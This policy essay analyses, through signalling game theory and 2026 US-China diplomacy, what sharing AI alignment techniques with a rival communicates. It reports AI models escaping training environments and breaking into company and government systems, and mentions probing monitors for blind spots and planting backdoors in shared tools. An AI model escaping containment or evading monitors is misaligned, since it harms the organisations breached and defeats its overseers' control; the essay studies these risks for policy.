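# What offering AI alignment techniques to a rival state signals

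## What is being offered, and why a rival has to interpret it

An AI alignment technique is a method for making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, or for checking that it does. A state that has such methods can keep them or offer them to a rival that is building powerful AI. The United States and China build the world's most powerful models, and either could make such an offer. The other would get some useful engineering and a reason to revise its opinion of the state that offered it.

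Suppose Washington offers Beijing a method for catching an AI model that behaves well during testing but differently once customers use it. The offer includes the software, a description of how it works and a week with the engineers who built it. Officials in Beijing have to decide both whether to use the method and what the offer means. They could take it as evidence that the United States means China no harm, or as an admission that American engineers have seen something in their own models that frightens them. They could also suspect a manoeuvre to slow Chinese developers down, get American software into Chinese laboratories or win credit with other countries.

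How officials respond depends on which of these interpretations they accept. Those who believe in the goodwill might reciprocate. Those who see an admission might check their own models more carefully, or might conclude that the American programme is in trouble and speed up. Those who see a manoeuvre will probably refuse, even if the method works.

### Alignment techniques and loss of control

Developers train modern AI systems on large amounts of data rather than writing their behaviour line by line, so a model may do things that nobody asked for. Alignment techniques are meant to prevent this, and they apply at different stages of a model's development and use.

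Some alignment techniques shape the model during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict those judgements, and the developers train the original model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. The known weakness is that people sometimes prefer an answer that looks good but is wrong.

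Other techniques leave the model unchanged and help people judge how far to trust it. Evaluators can put a model in a sealed computing environment, give it a task that is easier to finish by breaking a rule, and record what it does. Once the model is in use, a monitor (often another AI model) can check each step the model takes and alert a person when a step looks wrong.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. The publicly known incidents of 2026 fell short of that, but they showed how a system can leave the environment its developers put it in. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists several. In July, a large group of OpenAI models escaped from their training environment and broke into the systems of OpenAI itself and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic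 later found that its models had compromised three other organisations that month. Gemini, from Google, and Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also acted outside the limits of safety evaluations. Developers in both the United States and China therefore have the problem that alignment techniques address.

### Why a state might want its rival's AI to be safer

The plainest reason to offer a rival alignment techniques is that an escaped AI system can cross borders. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A Chinese model could get into an American bank's systems in the same way, so the bank's owners would gain from better containment in a Chinese laboratory.

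The other worry is mistaken retaliation. If a Chinese model broke into an American power company during a test, officials in Washington would see an intrusion from China and have to decide quickly whether somebody had ordered it. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as summarised by EconoTimes, that the two countries have not settled which incidents to report to each other or what to do after a report, so one side could misread a technical event as an attack. If a shared method keeps the rival's models inside their test environment, the state that shared it does not have to make that decision. The two states do not need to be friends for this to help. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University making the same point about a proposed alert system, which he said rests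 on "the existence of shared vulnerabilities" and does not require strategic trust to come first.

One argument against offering alignment techniques is that a rival with unreliable AI is a weaker competitor, and a government that thinks the race decides everything may prefer that. President Trump wrote in September 2026 that whoever wins AI wins. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that month that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous and that the United States should keep its restrictions on chip sales to China. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), he also wrote in that essay that pacing AI development worldwide would require China's cooperation.

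A government can have reasons both to help a rival and to hold back, and the rival cannot see which of them led to a given offer. The rival therefore has to interpret the offer, which it would not need to do if every state plainly gained from a safer rival.

### The forms an offer can take

The same technique can reach a rival in quite different ways:

- Open publication. A laboratory or government puts a paper or code where anyone can read it, and the rival gets it along with everybody else. Much alignment research already travels like this, including the original work on human feedback.
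- A private briefing. Officials or scientists tell their counterparts what they have learned, without handing over anything that the other side can run.
- A technical exchange. Specialists from both countries meet, usually more than once, and each side contributes. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution has suggested, EconoTimes reported, that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive.
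- A transfer of tools. The sender supplies working software, test sets or monitoring models, perhaps with engineers to install them. This gives the most and also demands the most trust. The receiver has to run a rival's code, and the sender shows how its own safeguards work.

Companies hold most of the techniques, which makes every form of offer except open publication difficult for governments in practice. An American official who wanted to hand over a monitoring tool would usually have to get it from a company first. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their products in China. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told the reporters Lim and Kok that companies on both sides would keep pressing for an advantage whatever the governments arranged. Lim and Kok listed the private sector's absence among the gaps in the current talks.

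### Signals, and a used car

In game theory, when one party knows something that another must guess, the party that acts is the sender, and the party that watches and draws a conclusion is the receiver. The sender's type is what the receiver cannot observe about the sender.

Someone selling a used car, for example, knows whether the car is sound, but the buyer does not. The seller's type is therefore "has a good car" or "has a bad car". Saying that the car runs beautifully is cheap talk because it costs the seller nothing, and the buyer learns nothing from it because a seller of either type could say it.

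Now suppose the seller can offer to pay for all repairs in the first year, and that this warranty lets the seller charge $1,000 more. A good car will need about $200 of repairs in that year and a bad one about $3,000, so offering the warranty would gain the owner of a good car about $800 and lose the owner of a bad car about $2,000. Only owners of good cars will offer it, so a buyer who sees the warranty can infer that the car is sound. The warranty is a costly signal, meaning one that is informative because it is more expensive, or less worthwhile, for one type of sender than for another. The types separate, meaning that they act differently and their actions reveal their type.

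If the bad car needed only $600 of repairs, however, its owner would still come out $400 ahead and would offer the warranty too. The two types would then pool, meaning that they would act alike, and the buyer would be back to guessing. A gesture is informative because it is harder for one type than for the other, so the receiver learns nothing from one that is equally hard for both, however hard it is.

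A minister's statement that AI safety is in everyone's interest is close to cheap talk. The rival can learn about the sender's intentions from an offer of alignment techniques only if a hostile state would lose more or gain less by making it than a benign one would. This is much harder to establish than it is with the car. The buyer knows roughly what repairs cost, but the rival has to estimate what the technique is worth to the sender, who has every reason to exaggerate.

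The warranty is also evidence about only one hidden fact, the condition of the car, while an offer of alignment techniques is evidence about both the sender's intentions and the state of its own AI systems. The offer can raise the receiver's opinion of one while lowering its opinion of the other.

### A nuclear precedent for the idea

The idea of sharing AI safety methods with an adversary draws on experience with nuclear weapons. Jason Matheny, an American researcher and security official, called for a permissive action link for AI. A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. During the Cold War, American officials saw a benefit in the Soviet Union having these locks too. A 2021 recommendation by the US National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created to advise on the technology, reflects the same idea. The political scientist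 Jeffrey Ding discusses Matheny's proposal and the commission's recommendation in a paper on sharing nuclear safety technology.

The comparison is loose in at least one respect, because engineers can test whether a lock holds, while no alignment technique yet comes with that kind of assurance. A state that offers one therefore cannot be sure the technique works on its own models.

### What the United States and China have offered each other

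By early December 2026, neither government had publicly made the other a formal offer of alignment techniques. They had agreed to hold talks and warn each other of serious incidents, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he expected an exchange of testing methods to follow.

When Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, the two sides discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it. Bessent said at the time that he did not think such discussions would happen if China were leading the race. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* quotes him as saying that the United States would put in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then roll them out to the world.

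Before anyone had offered a technique, observers in China were already interpreting the American interest in more than one way. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) credited the Beijing meeting with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. When news of planned talks came out in July, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators attributed the talks to American fear that China was gaining the upper hand. Bessent had attributed them to an American lead.

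On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. He said afterwards that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that the officials also discussed sharing information on AI risks. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue and placed it under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026), so economic officials were the first to handle the subject.

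Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Trump wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and spoke of keeping AI "always under human control". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, read this as an early sign that the administration's public posture did not fully match its private diplomacy. Chinese officials therefore have to work out which American officials to believe before they can interpret their proposals.

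The first accounts of that summit, such as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) on 25 September, said it had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House released a fact sheet announcing a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency, confirmed both. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. Earlier lines of communication between the two countries have not always worked. In 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

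An alert of this kind informs the rival that something has gone wrong, whereas an alignment technique would help prevent the problem.

Bessent came closest to an offer on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices" on how to test advanced models before release and how to keep people in charge of the technology (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Methods for testing models are alignment techniques, so he was describing an exchange of such techniques, but he proposed no terms and named no method or recipient.

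Beijing may not have heard an offer at all. Shi and Liu's (2026) Xinhua report on the same speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, mentioned the dialogue and the shared risks but not the exchange of practices. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary of the September agreement did not list testing or human authority as areas of work either. Xinhua's omission may mean little, since a short news report leaves out many things.

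Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Nine days later, Udinmwen reported that neither side had explained how this would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). At the Shenzhen gathering, Trump also opposed global rules for AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

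Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese entities can rent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Within a week, then, Chinese officials could hear an American minister look forward to exchanging testing methods and see the same government tighten its hardware controls. Hass had already described this mixture of conciliatory gestures and competitive actions in September, in *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026), and judged that Beijing had not let its guard down. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

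## How an offer can show benign intent

Reassurance means persuading a rival that one does not intend to attack or exploit it. Words alone rarely do this. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that trustworthy states can reassure each other through friendly acts if they are willing to take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy states are. Offering alignment techniques is such a risk because the sender gives something away before it knows how the rival will use it.

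### How much trust is enough

In Kydd's model, two states each choose whether to cooperate or hold back, and neither knows whether the other is benign or hostile. If the other state cooperates, a benign state prefers to cooperate too, while a hostile state prefers to take advantage of it.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) uses simple payoffs to show how benign and hostile states differ. A benign state gets 2 if both sides cooperate, 1 if it exploits a cooperative partner by holding back, 0 if both hold back, and −1 if it cooperates and its partner holds back. A hostile state gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploiting its partner, with the other payoffs unchanged. It therefore does better by holding back, whatever its partner does.

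A benign state's best choice depends on its trust, *t*, the probability it assigns to the other side being benign. If a benign partner will cooperate and a hostile one will not, cooperating brings 2 with probability *t* and −1 otherwise, an average of 3*t* − 1. Holding back brings 1 with probability *t* and 0 otherwise, an average of *t*. Cooperating is therefore the better choice when *t* is above 0.5.

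If two benign governments each think there is a 0.3 probability that the other is benign, both will hold back and get a payoff of 0, although both would have got 2 by cooperating. Neither has made a mistake, given what it knew. A limit on training the largest AI models could fail in this way, because each government might gladly keep to the limit if the other did, but lose badly by keeping to it alone.

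### A first step of the right size

Kydd's solution is to add an earlier round in which the two states face the same choice over something else, usually something less important. Each state sees what the other did before making the main decision. Sharing an alignment technique could be the early round, and the limit on training could be the main one.

The size of the first step matters a great deal. Suppose that both states start with trust of 0.3, and that each expects the other to treat cooperation in the first round as proof of benign intent and holding back as proof of hostility. With the payoffs above, each type can expect these totals over the two rounds:

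| First-round stakes (main round = 1) | Benign state: cooperates first | Benign state: holds back first | Hostile state: cooperates first | Hostile state: holds back first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 1.20 |

When the stakes are 0.2, both benign and hostile states cooperate. The hostile state gives up little now and can exploit a trusting partner later, so cooperating doesn't reveal which type a state is. When the stakes are 2, even a benign state is too afraid of exploitation to cooperate first. At the middle value, only the benign state cooperates, so cooperating shows that a state is benign.

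For any trust *t* below 0.5, these payoffs produce separation when the first-round stakes lie between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). With trust of 0.3, the range is 0.6 to 1.5. With trust of 0.1, it is only 0.2 to 0.25, and two governments could hardly hit a range that narrow on purpose. Kydd's result is hopeful because some workable range exists however little the two sides trust each other, but very distrustful states have almost no room for error.

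Offensive realists, who think that states can never be confident of each other's intentions, doubt that the range exists in practice. They argue that any gesture safe enough for a frightened state to make is also safe enough for a hostile state, so it can't show benign intent. Kydd replies that both types of state lose equally if the other side exploits them, but only the hostile state also passes up a gain when it cooperates, so the benign state is always a little readier to take the risk.

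How strongly an offer of alignment techniques shows benign intent depends on how much a hostile state would give up by making it. A hostile United States that helped China contain its models would give up the chance that an accident would stall China's programme. That chance may not be worth much to the United States, because the accident could also spread to American networks.

### How far an offer should change the rival's mind

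Real states do not separate as neatly as the types in the model. Some benign governments never make an offer, perhaps because a legislature objects, and some hostile ones do. The receiver then has to work with probabilities, and Bayes' rule gives the belief it should hold after seeing an offer:

P(benign | offer) = P(offer | benign) × P(benign) ÷ [P(offer | benign) × P(benign) + P(offer | hostile) × P(hostile)]

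Suppose Beijing thinks the United States is benign with probability 0.3, and that a benign United States would offer alignment techniques with probability 0.8 and a hostile one with probability 0.2. Out of 100 possible versions of the United States, 30 are benign, of which 24 make the offer, and 70 are hostile, of which 14 make it. An offer therefore comes from a benign United States in 24 of 38 cases, so Beijing's belief should rise from 0.3 to about 0.63. That is above the threshold of 0.5, so a benign China would now cooperate in the main round.

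Suppose instead that a hostile United States would make the offer with probability 0.7, because it too fears an accident in Chinese laboratories. The number of hostile senders rises from 14 to 49, so only 24 of the 73 offers come from a benign sender. Beijing's belief that the United States is benign therefore rises only to about 0.33. The offer includes the same software and engineers as before, but it gives China almost no additional reason to cooperate.

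With these numbers, the offer raises Beijing's belief that the United States is benign above the threshold only if a hostile United States would make the same offer less than about 34 per cent of the time. Beijing cannot look up how often a hostile United States would do so. If it thought 20 per cent and 70 per cent equally likely to be right, it should use the average of 45 per cent, and its belief would reach about 43 per cent, which is below the threshold.

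A government that wants its offers to count as evidence of goodwill has to accept that withholding them will count against it. If hostile governments rarely make such offers, Beijing's belief that a government is benign should fall from 0.3 to about 0.10 when that government makes none. If hostile governments make them with probability 0.7, the belief should fall only to about 0.22.

### When the sender is also protecting itself

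The more an offer serves the sender's own safety, the less the rival can learn from it about the sender's goodwill. Suppose the United States loses 3 units in money and secrecy by sharing a containment tool, and a hostile American government would lose another 4 because it wants Chinese laboratories to suffer setbacks. If safer Chinese laboratories are worth 5 to the United States, a benign government gains 2 by making the offer and a hostile one loses 2, so only the benign one makes it. If a bad accident raises that value to 9, a hostile government gains 2 by making the offer. Both kinds of government would then make it, and China could not tell from the offer which kind it faced.

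Offers are therefore likely to be most frequent when the rival can learn least from them about the other side's intent. After the AI escapes of July 2026, any American government had reason to worry about what a Chinese model might do. An offer in 2024 would have been harder to explain as self-protection, so it would have been better evidence of goodwill.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers whether the United States could reassure other countries by paying researchers to make its own AI models follow written rules of conduct. It suggests that this spending may have little value as a signal unless a public declaration of restraint accompanies it, because developers and governments want obedient models anyway. The same reasoning applies to spending on another state's models, at least where an accident could also harm the state that pays.

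An offer to share an alignment technique can be better evidence of benign intent when the benefits stay inside the rival's country. Even a hostile American government would have reason to share a method that keeps a Chinese model from breaking into foreign networks, because it protects Americans. That government would have little reason to share a method that keeps a Chinese hospital's model from recommending the wrong dose, which protects Chinese patients but does almost nothing for American security. Beijing could therefore learn more about American goodwill from an offer of the hospital method, even though the other method deals with the greater danger.

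A self-interested offer may still be worth accepting. If Beijing concludes that Washington is only protecting itself, it can expect Washington to want the tool to work. But it cannot infer from the offer how Washington would behave when the two countries' interests conflict.

### Four kinds of cost

A sender can make its offer more believable by attaching costs to it, and it matters when the sender bears them and whether it can avoid them. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make a threat or commitment credible. They can sink costs by doing something expensive now, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by arranging to face a penalty later if they break their word, usually punishment by voters. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater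 risk of war.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two types of cost to this classification. The sender incurs sunk costs now, whatever it does later, and incurs the costs of tied hands later, only if it breaks its word. Instalment costs also come later, but the sender incurs them whatever it does, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. Reducible costs come now, but the sender can offset them by doing what it said it would. For instance, a government that builds bomb shelters pays for them immediately and gets some of the value back if it carries out its threat to fight.

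Quek's examples mostly concern threats, where keeping one's word means fighting. In reassurance it means leaving the rival alone. An offer of alignment techniques could include all four kinds of cost:

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of its later conduct | Example in an alignment offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | None | Engineers' time and the secrets disclosed with the tool |
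| Instalment | Later | None | Years of updates as the rival's models change |
| Tying hands | Later | Pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise not to use the tool for spying |
| Reducible | Now | Recovers the cost by keeping its word | A deposit in a third country, forfeited if the tool contains hidden access |

Most of what a sender would naturally spend on such an offer is either sunk or paid in instalments. The instalments are less certain to be paid, because a new administration could cancel later updates to the techniques. Quek points out that instalment costs may need a separate promise to back them up, and that promise would be a tied-hands signal.

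Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023), writing for CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, applied the four kinds to AI. They classed public commitments to test models as tying hands, spending on testing facilities as a sunk cost, and sustained verification of AI systems as an instalment cost. They classed investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect, as a reducible cost. A developer recoups some of that money through a better understood product. A hostile government's developers would too, so the investment reveals little about intentions unless recouping the money depends on peaceful conduct.

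When Bessent spoke in November about exchanging best practices, he had given up nothing in advance and promised nothing specific enough for anyone to hold him to it.

### When the later prize is dominance

Even an offer that requires a large sacrifice may fail to reassure a rival that fears the sender will soon be far stronger. Patell and Guest, of the research organisations GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, consider a case in which the United States is on course for a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival and keep doing so. They doubt that AI will necessarily provide such an advantage, but they worry that other governments might expect it to and might attack first to prevent it. They ask how the United States could show that it would not use its advantage to threaten another country's survival. They discuss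 restraint in general, not the sharing of alignment techniques with a rival.

One obstacle to showing benign intent is the power-shift problem, which is that a signal has to be informative about a future in which the sender has far more power than it has today. If other states can still punish a government, its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do once they could not. And if advanced AI makes the United States many times richer, a sum that is a real sacrifice today may be trivial by then.

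The type-shift problem is that intentions change. Voters replace governments, and the same officials may want different things once dominance is within reach. Even if Beijing is right that the people who made the offer mean well, others may be in power by then.

Patell and Guest use a small model to show why sunk costs cannot help here. The sender, which is either restrained or aggressive, chooses how much to spend on a signal. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack, which would harm both sides. If the rival does not attack, the sender gets its decisive advantage, which the aggressive type values more than the restrained type does.

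Suppose a sender loses 10 if it is attacked, and an aggressive sender values dominance at 50. A restrained sender will give up as much as 10 to be believed, because that averts the attack. An aggressive sender will give up as much as 60, because it averts the attack and also gains dominance. Any signal that requires too great a sacrifice for the aggressive sender therefore requires far too great a sacrifice for the restrained one. The used-car warranty works the other way, because the owner of a good car can more easily afford to offer one. Instalment costs fail to separate the two types of sender for the same reason that these signals do.

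Kydd's model also leads to a similar conclusion. With trust of 0.3, the first step had to put at risk at least 0.6 times as much as the main round. If permanent dominance is at stake in the main round, sharing a tool or training course risks far less than that, and a hostile sender would lose little by being helpful until then. A series of growing steps could build trust gradually, but the last step would still put much more at risk than the ones before it.

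Tying hands instead relies on a penalty for breaking the promise. If the penalty is greater than the 50 that dominance is worth, even an aggressive sender keeps its promise, so the rival no longer needs to know which type it is dealing with. Such a penalty is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain by it. Foreign governments normally punish each other in later dealings, but a dominant state could ignore them. Patell and Guest think that some loss of reputation would still hurt, though probably not enough by itself to deter the sender.

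They see more promise in reducible costs. The United States could house a large number of AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States turned on a rival. But the chips might be worth too little to deter a government that could dominate the world, and that government might be able to take them back by force.

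The paper also discusses making domination impossible, for example with AI systems that reliably refuse to take part in it. Developers cannot yet build systems that refuse that reliably, and a rival would struggle to confirm that there were no other systems that would take part. Better alignment techniques would help with the first problem, so exchanging them could help reassure a rival by making refusals more reliable, even where the exchange fails as a signal of intent.

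The type-shift problem is that a restrained sender may later turn aggressive. Suppose the rival would lose 10 by attacking and 100 by being dominated. Under Patell and Guest's condition, the rival holds off only while the chance of such a shift is no more than 10 divided by 100, or 0.10. If the chance were 3 per cent each year, the cumulative chance would pass that limit in the fourth year, even if the rival were certain of the sender's goodwill at the beginning. The sender therefore has to confirm its goodwill repeatedly, which favours a continuing exchange over a single gift. Patell and Guest argue for regular diplomacy on the same grounds.

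All this assumes the rival is sure the United States will get a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest consider that assumption unrealistic. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is close to it, or that the United States would use it to destroy anyone. It may also expect to catch up later, in which case US restraint has to last only until then. Each of these views reduces the reassurance the rival needs.

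The earlier numbers show how much difference this makes. Before the offer, Beijing put the chance of American hostility at 0.7. The more informative of the two offers, which a hostile United States would make with probability 0.2, lowers that to about 0.37. If American dominance were certain, the danger would also be 0.37, far above the limit of 0.10. But if Beijing sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, and a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so, the overall danger is a quarter of 0.37, or about 0.09, just below the limit. The less informative offer leaves the danger at about 0.17, which is still above the limit.

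An offer of alignment techniques is most likely to reassure a rival while the rival is still unsure where AI is heading. If Beijing became convinced that American dominance was imminent, Washington would need to make much stronger commitments to reassure it.

### Whether people believe costly signals

These models assume that receivers understand what a costly act implies. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, tested this in three controlled experiments in which one player could pay a sunk cost to make a threat more convincing. He randomly gave some senders more reason to stand firm, and they were more likely to pay. Contrary to the senders' expectations, receivers were about as likely to back down with the costly signal as without it. When the threat had cost nothing, 51 per cent backed down in an online version and 56 per cent in a laboratory version.

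The signal in those experiments was a small one, costing 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. Quek later varied the cost with 1,707 American adults, whom he recruited online in December 2017. They read about a country that threatened war over disputed territory. Each person saw one of the four kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10, and rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

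| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Of the four types of cost, only reducible costs made the threat more credible at a low level than no cost did. For instalment costs, even the difference between no cost and a high cost could have been due to chance. One explanation, which Fearon had anticipated, is that a half-hearted gesture draws attention to what the sender was unwilling to give up. If the pattern carries over from threats to reassurance, a brief summary of American testing methods might reassure Beijing no more than a friendly speech would.

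Recipients can also give credit for effort that doesn't show the sender is trustworthy. In *Real-effort and Communication*, Bradley (2024) had people make promises that took more or less effort to send. Recipients trusted the laborious promises more often, but the people who sent them were not significantly more trustworthy, and recipients did not believe they were when asked directly. People may therefore respond to sacrifices that don't distinguish trustworthy senders from untrustworthy ones, while being slow to react to sacrifices that do.

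Yoder and Haynes's test of Kydd's model is the experiment closest to an alignment offer, because it was about reassurance rather than threats. Over 18 sessions at Purdue University, 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, played the two-round game for money, producing 8,046 observations. A computer paired the players at random and assigned each one a type, benign or hostile. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The first-round stakes ranged from 0.2 to 2 times those of the second round. Between the rounds, players guessed their partner's type and earned 50 cents if they were right.

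The results were in the direction Kydd's theory predicts. Benign players sent fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative signals when the first-round stakes were lowest, and nearly 85 per cent when they were highest. Players trusted a cooperative partner more when cooperation had been riskier. Pairs of benign players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were in the middle of the range.

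Real benign pairs cooperated much less than the theory implies. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, perfectly rational benign pairs would have cooperated every time in the second round. With all levels of trust combined, the highest rate among real pairs was just over 40 per cent. The rate peaked at 54 per cent when players began with a two-thirds chance of facing a benign partner. When they began with a one-third chance, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at middling stakes, where in theory they had a good chance of success.

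Some of this was excessive pessimism. In conditions where a rational benign player should have cooperated in the first round, players held back 43.4 per cent of the time. With high trust and first-round stakes of 0.6, holding back earned an expected 65 cents instead of 91. Players who held back also learned less from their partners. After seeing a partner cooperate, they raised their trust by 0.189 on average, against 0.254 for players who had cooperated. Those who held back guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, against 79 per cent for those who cooperated.

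Yoder and Haynes allow that officials might reason more carefully than undergraduates and come closer to what the theory predicts. But the students had an easier task. They knew the exact payoffs and the true odds of facing a benign partner, and they had no history with that partner to make them suspicious. Officials in Beijing would have to estimate what an American offer was worth to a hostile government before they could judge what it showed about American intent.

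## What the offering state gives up

To judge how much goodwill an offer of alignment techniques shows, Beijing needs some idea of what the United States gives up by making it. The technique may make Chinese AI stronger as well as safer, the exchange may reveal American secrets, and the officials who approve it may suffer politically. The engineers' time matters less than any of these risks.

### How safety work can strengthen a rival

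A capability externality is a gain in an AI system's performance that comes as a by-product of a safety technique. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (RAND, 2025) explains how several common kinds of safety work can produce one.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give the answers its raters prefer, whatever those preferences are. RAND, an American policy research organisation, pointed out that it can instil Communist Party ideology as readily as American values. It can also make a model more capable. If a Chinese laboratory received an American training system meant to make models more honest, its engineers could keep the software and tell the raters to prefer answers that solve harder programming problems. The basic method has been public for years, so a government could offer only refinements to it, and those tend to improve commercial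 products too.

Tests for dangerous capabilities can help a rival build those capabilities. A test of whether a model can break into computer networks might consist of practice networks and a program that records which break-ins succeed. Developers can run a model through the test thousands of times and train it on the successful attempts to make it better at hacking.

Evaluators also need ways to draw out a model's best performance, or they will underestimate the danger. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This greatly improved results on many tasks, and some developers now build it into the standing instructions of their reasoning models. A state that shared its newest techniques of this kind would directly improve its rival's models.

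Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model, largely so that developers can show it is safe enough for its intended use. According to RAND, their discoveries have in a few cases inspired new designs that made AI systems more efficient but no safer. Efficiency matters a great deal to Chinese developers because US export controls leave them short of advanced chips. If Washington shared such a discovery, it would partly undo the effect of those controls. Nobody knows in advance which findings will lead to more efficient designs, so this loss is hard to estimate.

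Even a technique that doesn't make a model more capable may strengthen the rival, because armies and companies use AI for more tasks when they can rely on it. RAND counted this as a disadvantage for the United States, since more controllable AI could make China a more formidable competitor.

### Secrets and sabotage

Some joint research requires each side to reveal information that has little to do with alignment. Bucknall and colleagues mention studies of how much damage AI-driven hacking could do to a country's digital infrastructure. Researchers would need to know that infrastructure in detail, and few governments would show it to a rival.

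Sharing a monitoring model exposes the sender's defences. If Chinese engineers could run an American monitor as often as they liked, they could look for the kinds of misbehaviour it misses and use what they found against American systems that rely on the same monitor.

Building tools together also gives each side a chance to plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw it can use later. If the two countries jointly developed a tool for checking that both were keeping to an AI agreement, for example, one might leave a flaw that let it cheat unnoticed. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. That would make sabotage harder, but it would also reveal the tool to everyone else.

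The offering state can gain information as well as lose it. In July 2026, former US officials argued that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That insight is a good reason for the United States to hold talks, but it makes an offer less convincing as a friendly gesture, because a hostile American government would want it just as much, perhaps more.

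### The political price

On 29 January 2025, the day before RAND published its commentary, the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). The bill would have barred Americans from doing AI research with any Chinese university, laboratory or company, or transferring information about AI research to them. It made no exception for safety research. Organisations would have faced fines of up to $100 million and individuals up to $1 million, and offenders would have lost federal contracts and grants. Hawley said in the press release *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* that money and data flowing into Chinese AI would "ultimately be used against the United States".

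Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, warned that the bill could damage America's own technical dominance. AGORA (2025), a database of AI legislation, lists the bill as proposed but not enacted. The bill is still useful evidence of how Congress might respond if an administration asked American companies to share their alignment techniques with China.

By 2026 more legislators were asking for talks with China, and the best-documented requests came from Democrats. *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, 2026) announced a letter in which 29 House members asked for shared safety standards, a crisis channel and a dialogue between American and Chinese AI researchers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* reports that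 Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues called for a formal agreement on guardrails and testing standards. A dialogue between researchers might lead them to share techniques, but it would not require them to.

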